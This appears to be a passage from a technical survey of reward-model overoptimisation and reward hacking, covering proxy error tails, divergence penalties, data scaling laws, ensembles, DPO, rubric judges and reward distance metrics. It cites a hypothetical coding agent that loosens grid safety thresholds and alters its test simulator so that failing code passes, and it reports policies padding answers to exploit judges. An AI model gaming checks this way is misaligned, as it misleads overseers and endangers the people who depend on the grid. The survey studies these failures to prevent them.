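To find out which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, so the team searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, but its average proxy score would be only 0.026 higher. Such a small gain for so large a divergence is evidence against heavy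 tails. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the distribution of the scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of the errors.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, overoptimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the target, since outputs that exploit the proxy may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open models too.

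Even a mild dependence between the error and the target score can undo the guarantee. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, target scores are normal with variance 1. Outputs with a target score between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every target score. Among outputs with a proxy score above 1, the average target score is 0.74. Above 3.5, it is 0.31, because almost all such scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors. At still higher thresholds, the average slowly approaches 1, because the noisy outputs with target scores near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. (Kwa and colleagues instead give the limit as 0.) Light-tailed, unbiased noise can therefore make the average target score rise and then fall if the noise is concentrated in mediocre outputs.

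Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on the target score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which the target averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors occur mainly in outputs with low target scores. If the share of errors above $x$ is $1/x^2$, outputs with a proxy score above 100 have an average target score of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of $1/x^3$, the average is about 0.000001. The damage therefore depends on which outputs have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

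### Correlation that holds only under the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires a proxy to have correlation $r$ with the target only over behaviour that the reference policy produces. In their traffic simulator, cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving doesn't show whether average speed still tracks the target when cars block the ramps.

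They derived a limit on how much damage is possible. Let $G_p$ and $G_t$ be the gains in proxy and target over the reference policy, each divided by that score's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

$$G_t \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is 1 less than the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of how many times more likely that behaviour has become. If $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a target gain of at least 0.19. With the same $r$ and proxy gain but $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound allows the target score to fall by up to 0.25.

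Chi-squared divergence penalises increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. For the dangerous answer whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A chi-squared penalty therefore prevents optimisation from exploiting heavy-tailed errors, as long as the errors have a finite variance.

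Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the states that policies reach as well as the actions they choose in each state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step chooses similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing both.

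They tested the penalties in five settings. The figures are median target scores over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
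| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The advantage is large for glucose and the gridworld. For the language model, where a larger reward model served as the target, the advantage is smaller than the variation between runs of the KL method. Picking the best penalty strength also requires target scores. The theory gives a recommended strength based on $r$, but estimating $r$ requires some observations of the target.

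Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered the earlier guarantee weak and calculated the exact worst case among all targets with the given correlation:

$$G_t \ge r\,G_p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_p^2}.$$

The second term now counts only the part of the divergence that does not contribute to raising the proxy score. With $r$ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2$ = 1.2, the guaranteed target gain rises from 0.43 to 0.53. In the experiments, policies trained on this objective had better worst-case scores than policies trained with Laidlaw's method.

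Neither guarantee covers behaviour that the reference policy never produces. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation does not constrain the target there, so the worst case has no lower limit. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so the guarantees formally apply, but the chi-squared divergence for a truly novel answer is enormous. The protection therefore works by discouraging new behaviour, even when it would be good.

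### A very capable optimiser with a fixed proxy

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the opposite extreme, an agent that understands its environment and completely optimises a proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Designers choose it before the agent learns about the environment and do not change it afterwards.

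They compare this agent with two baselines. One is the best policy that contains no information about the environment or the target, such as a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and does nothing useful and nothing very harmful. The other is a capable agent that optimises a reward function unrelated to what people want, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these baselines. If the threshold equals the value of the uninformed policy, any performance worse than that policy's is catastrophic.

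Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the target that a proxy must contain to avoid this:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\bigr).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the target score when the agent optimises the best unrelated reward function. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these averages.

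A simplified case explains the factor $1/p$. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be achievable, but the designers do not know which. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. This takes a million times as much information as doing so for one group.

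If $V^\dagger$ = 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, so human comparisons alone would provide enough information only if there were at least 4 million of them, far more than the 64,832 in the summarisation dataset. But a reward model starts from a network trained on a vast amount of human text, which also contains information about preferences.

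Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored by a proxy that counts outages and passed simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and a severe blackout becomes more likely. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

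This estimate depends on how rare safe outcomes are as well as how long an outcome takes to describe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, even if describing it in full takes a terabyte. For the divergence in the theorem to reach a terabyte with $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be about $2^{-1.6 \times 10^{13}}$. That is conceivable if almost every possible sequence of events is disordered and worthless, but nobody has measured whether this is true.

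The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, but people's preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues proved a second version in which outcomes form groups with identical values and the proxy generalises perfectly within each group. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are achievable in the same circumstances. But a group as broad as "the grid keeps running" might be achievable in almost every environment in one way or another, in which case $p$ is close to 1 and the factor of a million disappears.

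The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is achievable. If leaving things roughly as they are is easy and fairly good, a proxy needs less information to be safe. The theorem does not apply to proxies that score actions directly, to proxies that designers keep correcting as they watch the agent, or to agents that stop short of full optimisation.

For that last case, Marklund and colleagues proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that uninformed policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value. Their proof does not show how to find that pressure without access to the target. It is unclear how far the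 main theorem applies to systems whose training stops early and whose weights then stay fixed, because such systems may not optimise any outcome-based score once they are in use.

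## How data, retraining, ensembles and the kind of proxy change the curve

The way engineers build the proxy affects how high the target score climbs and how far it falls afterwards. The 2022 experiments did not establish exactly how the gold score depends on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the largest gain a policy can achieve grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence in nats. The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the gain, so increasing only the larger one adds little.

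### Why the gain grows so slowly with data

The theory treats all possible answers as one long list. Each answer's target score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer on the list relevant with probability $p$, and people compare $M$ pairs of answers before anyone knows the prompt. Whatever the policy does with those comparisons, its expected gain Δ over the reference policy satisfies

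$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ comes from an inequality about how much an average can change when a distribution moves by $K$ nats. For any function $f$ of the chosen answer and its score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}].$$

The reference policy's choice of answer does not depend on target scores, so the score $R$ of its answer is normally distributed, and the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

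The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so its expected score stays at μ. The policy therefore cannot gain more than the expected amount by which the best relevant compared answer exceeds μ. The highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. This gives the second limit, except for the 1, which covers the case where no compared answer is relevant.

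Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to this bound. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals the full ranking, and the policy then favours the highest-ranked relevant answers. Its gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when $M$ and $K$ are large. Since the logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. Random errors in the labels do not change the form of the law, but it may take more comparisons before the law holds.

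If the law is right, the KL limit should grow with $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples.

However, the law describes a gain that levels off rather than falls. The proxy in the proof is each answer's expected target score given the comparisons. Its predicted gain equals the real gain on average, so optimising it harder can't lower the expected target score. Proxies used in practice are neural networks trained by gradient descent and have no such guarantee. The advice not to let $K$ outgrow $\log M$ therefore rests partly on the earlier experiments, in which gold scores did fall.

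### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and ran best-of-n at many values of n. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score, then fitted curves of the form $a + bf(M)$ to the results for ten amounts of data.

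The gain clearly grows more slowly than a power law. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two logarithmic forms. When the team drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of them, $\log M$ fitted this proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better in the tests.

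The $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ forms are hard to tell apart because a 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. At about 13,400 comparisons, $\log M$ has risen by half of its total increase and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 54%.

The fits also leave out $p$. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8 nats, so if every answer were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), $K$ would become the limit after a few thousand comparisons and the peak would stop rising. For data to remain the limit up to 300,000 comparisons, $p$ must be about 0.01 or less. But at $p = 0.01$, $\sqrt{\log(pM)}$ more than doubles over the range. The results therefore support slow growth with data more firmly than they support the exact formula.

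Larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons. Some of the improvement attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. The new law does not include the threshold near 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues reported, but only about three of the ten datasets were small enough to reveal one.

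The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. As an alternative to best-of-n, it used the exponential reweighting that reinforcement learning approximates, which only changed the weights on the same 8,192 answers. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and real policy training as the next tests.

### Retraining the proxy on fresh answers

All those comparisons came from a fixed reference policy. New comparisons may be more useful because they cover the answers that an optimised policy writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. The policy then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran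 with eight random seeds.

The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the reference policy each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Pooling gives the fourth proxy four times as much data as the first, so quantity explains part of the gain. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh data helps even when the amount stays the same.

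To compare whole distributions of scores, Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and calculated their maximum mean discrepancy. With $k(a,b)$ as a measure of similarity that is 1 for equal scores and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are independent proxy scores and $s$ and $s'$ are independent gold scores. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the proxy scores half the answers at 1 and half at −1, while the gold model scores nine-tenths of them at 0.33 and the rest at −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but with $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ the squared discrepancy is 0.28. The gold model has found a few terrible answers that the proxy cannot distinguish from many others.

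In every round, the discrepancy fell as the policy's answers came to resemble the proxy's latest training data, then rose again at high KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues found that a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design, and that the gains shrank after the third round.

These results do not directly test the 2022 prediction that $k$ rounds add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. The prediction assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, but the best design returned to the reference policy each time. It improved because its proxies got better, not because distance accumulated across rounds. The design closest to the assumption, which continued training the same policy, did worst, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. However, each round ran well past the peak, and the policy's answers became so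 uniform that later proxies could learn little from them. Stopping each round near its peak would be a fairer test. The shrinking gains are consistent with the formula, since $\log k$ also increases by less each round.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes fewer resources than full retraining and needs no new labels. Their proxy also takes the policy's internal activations as input, and they update only a small part of its network at each step. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general assistance, this raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same training with a fixed proxy. However, the update treats the proxy's own highest- and lowest-scored answers as the winner and loser. If the proxy overrates an answer enough to rank it first, the update strengthens the mistake, which fresh labels from people or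 a gold model could correct.

### Which errors do separately trained proxies share?

An ensemble uses several proxies trained on the labels already available. If they make different mistakes, their scores are least reliable for the answers they disagree on most. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same gold labels, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. If an answer scores 1 on four proxies and 6 on the fifth, the average is 2 and the lowest score is 1. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the average gives 0.

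For best-of-n, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, even with 25% of the labels wrong. The average did overoptimise with wrong labels. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the gain.

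Those proxies were trained on labels from a gold model, and many of their errors evidently differed between seeds. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

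After optimisation, the reward models no longer agreed. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. When one model picked the best of n answers, models from the same pretraining run rated that answer higher than models from other runs did. Some errors therefore come from pretraining, and fine-tuning with a new seed does not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the split-data experiments by Bai and colleagues may have understated the proxy–target gap because the paired reward models shared their pretraining data.

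Combining proxies from different pretraining runs worked better than combining proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. For summaries at the largest size, best-of-64 with a single proxy beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% when averaging five proxies with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% when averaging five with different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, scores from the larger reward model still fell in some runs, though least often with the pretraining ensembles.

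That larger model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies. Evaluating the same policies with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences, showed more overoptimisation. One would expect this if models trained on the same preferences share errors, although PaLM 2 has errors of its own.

Some of the shared errors were easy to see. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected answers, yet three of the five reward models pushed the policy towards lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out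 numbers. The members of the ensemble agreed in all these cases, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, policies trained on its average score converge to the policy that is optimal for the proxies' mean reward. That policy is also optimal for the target if the proxies have no shared bias, but adding more proxies does not remove a bias they share.

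The benefit of averaging more proxies soon runs out. In the earlier example, the target score has a variance of 1, and the shared and private errors each have a variance of 0.5. One proxy yields 0.5 points of target score per point of proxy score. Averaging five proxies reduces the private variance to 0.1 and raises the yield to 0.63, while averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.67.

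Training on comparisons determines a reward model's scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Two models in an ensemble can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way but give the same answer different scores, which makes the ensemble's lowest score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants by adding a small training penalty that keeps the average score of each pair of compared answers near zero.

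### Optimising preferences without a reward model

Overoptimisation might seem to require a reward model that the policy can exploit. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without one. Inverting the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

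Here β is the penalty coefficient. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and gives a loss that depends only on the policy, so the policy is in effect its own proxy. Training then makes preferred answers more likely, relative to the reference policy, than rejected ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two variants that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once,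 while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

A quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL, fitted these win rates about as well as Gao's reinforcement-learning formula. The best-of-n formula is also quadratic in $d$, so the experiment does not favour either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, that are equally likely at first, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which the labeller preferred A to B and one in which the labeller preferred B to A. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. The policy can therefore give each of them 50%, or give both almost nothing and put nearly all the probability on C, which no labeller has seen. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent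 from the data.

A separate reward model is equally unconstrained on unfamiliar answers, but the policy has to sample the overrated ones before training can reinforce them. With DPO, the same update that fits the comparisons can make unseen answers more likely. Accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC, so the fit to the comparisons does not show when this happens. Penalising length did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only feature being exploited.

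### Written rubrics

With a rubric, people or models list the criteria a good answer to each prompt must meet, and a judge model marks each one as met or not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the proxy easy to inspect, and one might hope it is also harder to exploit than a single learned score.

The policy still overoptimises. Yang and colleagues found that the stronger judge's score declined on medical questions and declined more steeply on science questions, where it fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran to the length limit. Almost all of the training judge's errors were wrong acceptances. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger judge accepted.

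The training judge's quality makes a large difference. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter policy against a stronger judge than GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both runs with the same panel of three models. A false credit in this table is a newly credited criterion that the whole panel rejected:

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
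| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False credits, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| False credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the last checkpoint |

In the medical domain, the policy exploited one judge more and more, but not a stronger judge whose agreement on ordinary answers was nine percentage points higher. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only covered the right topic. Changing to a stronger judge of the same kind may therefore reduce these errors without removing their causes.

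Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a known bias to a judge and look for the point where the rewards diverge. This gives rubric experiments some of the control of the gold-model design.

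Engineers can also make a weak judge harder to exploit by varying the criteria. Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues compared with standard training, scores all answers to a prompt on the same random subset of criteria. On the medical questions, removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peak hardly changed, and the training score on the full rubric stayed within half a point. Removing 60% was slightly worse than removing none.

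Dropout leaves each criterion's relative weight unchanged when averaged over many steps, so it does not correct the judge's mistakes. It does change the noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion everywhere, but they regard the explanation as an intuition. They ran each condition only once, and the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions when half the criteria were removed. An alternative to dropout, giving more weight to the criteria on which sampled answers differed most, lowered the stronger judge's average to 27.0%.

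A better judge or dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used strong judges to compare the original model with the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the original when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete, which is mostly what the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, where optimisation drove down whatever the proxy left out. The evidence that the rubrics caused the decline is correlational, and judges without a rubric have biases too. But the panel that exposed GPT-4o mini's errors used the same rubrics, so it could not have detected this failure.

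## Measuring the distance between a proxy and its target without optimising

The experiments described so far reveal a proxy's errors by optimising a policy against it and scoring the results. This takes a training run for every proxy, and a poor result may be caused by the training algorithm. Another approach is to compare the proxy's scores directly with the target's and express the difference as a single distance.

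### What a distance should capture

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons not to measure the distance between a proxy and its target with the obvious choice, the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores. First, a proxy that doubles every target score ranks all policies as the target does, but the L2 distance between them can be large. Second, a proxy that multiplies every target score by 0.001 is very close to its own negative in L2 distance, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

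Training a policy on the proxy can also fail to reveal an error. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states, which its user ranks A > B > C, while the proxy ranks them A > C > B. The trained agent goes to A, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

This loss is the regret against the best possible policy. To write it for tasks with many steps, let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the target $R$, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $\pi_R$ is the best policy for the target and $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the best for the proxy, then

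$$\text{regret} = J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R}).$$

In the example, regret is 0 while A is reachable and 1 afterwards. A useful distance should detect the error in both cases.

The distance should also not depend on differences that cannot affect any choice, such as scale and potential shaping. Engineers use potential shaping to speed up training by rewarding progress towards a goal. They give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so over a long run only the potential of the starting state remains, which the policy does not affect. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the best policy for some reward and environment.

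For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, the net effect of shaping is to add a constant to the reward for each prompt, and Bradley–Terry training leaves that constant undetermined.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) removes shaping from both rewards, correlates what is left, and converts the correlation into a distance.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, always ends up in the room it chooses, and has a discount factor of 0.5. The table gives invented rewards for a target and two proxies, P and Q, before and after removing shaping:

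| Move | Target | P | Q | Target, unshaped | P, unshaped | Q, unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −2 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −4 | −8 | 1 |
| Stay in room 2 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 8 | −1 |

Q differs from the target in only one entry. Its L2 distance from the target is 8, compared with 10.7 for P.

The formula for removing shaping is

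$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. In this example, the average target reward is 2 for a move that starts in room 1, 6 for one that starts in room 2, and 4 overall. Moving from room 1 to room 2 therefore gets 4 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. After this step P is exactly twice the target, because it is the target doubled and then shaped with a potential of 8 in room 2.

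EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the unshaped rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. With all four moves weighted equally, P has a correlation of 1 with the target and a distance of 0, while Q has a correlation of 0.18 and a distance of 0.64. Unlike maximum mean discrepancy, EPIC compares the scores move by move.

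The best policy for the target crosses to room 2 and stays there, which earns 13 points starting from room 1. The best policy for Q goes back and forth and earns 7.3 target points, so the regret is 5.7.

Gleave and colleagues proved that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the overall size of the target rewards. $K$ must be large enough that no move is ever more than $K$ times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. Here $K$ = 4, and the bound comes to more than 400 points, although the best policy earns only 13. The bound would say something useful about Q only if the distance were about 0.02 or less.

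If the coverage distribution leaves out a move that an optimal policy makes, no finite $K$ exists and the bound fails. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a proxy called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the target everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where its reward is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the target was 0.017 when they sampled moves from a policy acting at random, and 0.00005 when they used an expert that went straight to the goal. Mixing the two sets of moves raised the distance to 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the target, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the target.

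For learned proxies in the same maze, EPIC predicted policy scores well. Two proxies within 0.07 of the target produced policies that scored about −5.5, while two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies that scored −27 and −31. When the team moved the maze's wall, the first two proxies again did well and the other two badly.

### DARD and STARC

Because EPIC draws states independently, it compares rewards on some moves that cannot happen. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since such moves might become possible in a new environment, but a learned proxy has had no training on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot teleporting across a room, for which a learned score would be arbitrary. The paper's distance, DARD, uses the same steps as EPIC but draws next states from a model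 of the environment.

In a simulated robot-arm task, a proxy learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the target than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on it scored only 33, against 82 for the regression proxy. The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 for the preference proxy and 0.050 for the regression proxy, though the gap is small for such different results. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD poorly suited to tasks where neighbouring moves have almost the same reward, because noise in the proxy then dominates the comparison.

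Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that DARD has no proven regret bound and that impossible moves can still affect it. They define a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which are computed in three steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** This removes shaping and one other harmless difference. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 on arrival have the same expected value as rewards of 5 and 5, so no policy can gain by telling them apart. One formula that removes both differences is $\mathbb{E}_{S'}[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')]$, where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ under any fixed policy, such as choosing at random. In the two-room example, a random policy has target values of 6 and 10, so moving from room 1 to room 2 gets 4 − 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 3, the same as with EPIC.
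2. **Normalise.** Dividing each reward by its own size, such as its L2 length, removes differences of scale.
3. **Measure.** The last step takes the distance between the results. With L2 lengths throughout, this is 0 for P and 1.28 for Q, out of a maximum of 2.

Every STARC distance measures, up to constant factors, the angle between two rewards in the polytope that Karwowski and colleagues used to explain overoptimisation. For Q, the angle is 80°. In the A, B, C example, the distance rises from 1 to 2 when A becomes unreachable, because the proxy ranks the remaining states in exactly the wrong order.

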